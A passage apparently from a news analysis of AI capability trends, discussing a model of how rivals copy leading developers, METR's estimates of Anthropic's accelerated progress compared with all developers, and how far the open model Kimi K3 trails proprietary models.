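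The rate of copying in the model also stays constant as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if a bigger gap made catching up easier, the lead could level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. Secrecy could also slow copying. Anthropic told METR that it had removed material from the assessment to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

When METR included models from every developer, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's acceleration may look larger because METR's figures for its older models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The comparison therefore does not show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead. The open model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best proprietary models. A rival that stayed that far behind Anthropic would have trailed by about 4 points at Anthropic's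 old pace and would trail by about 7.5 at the new one.
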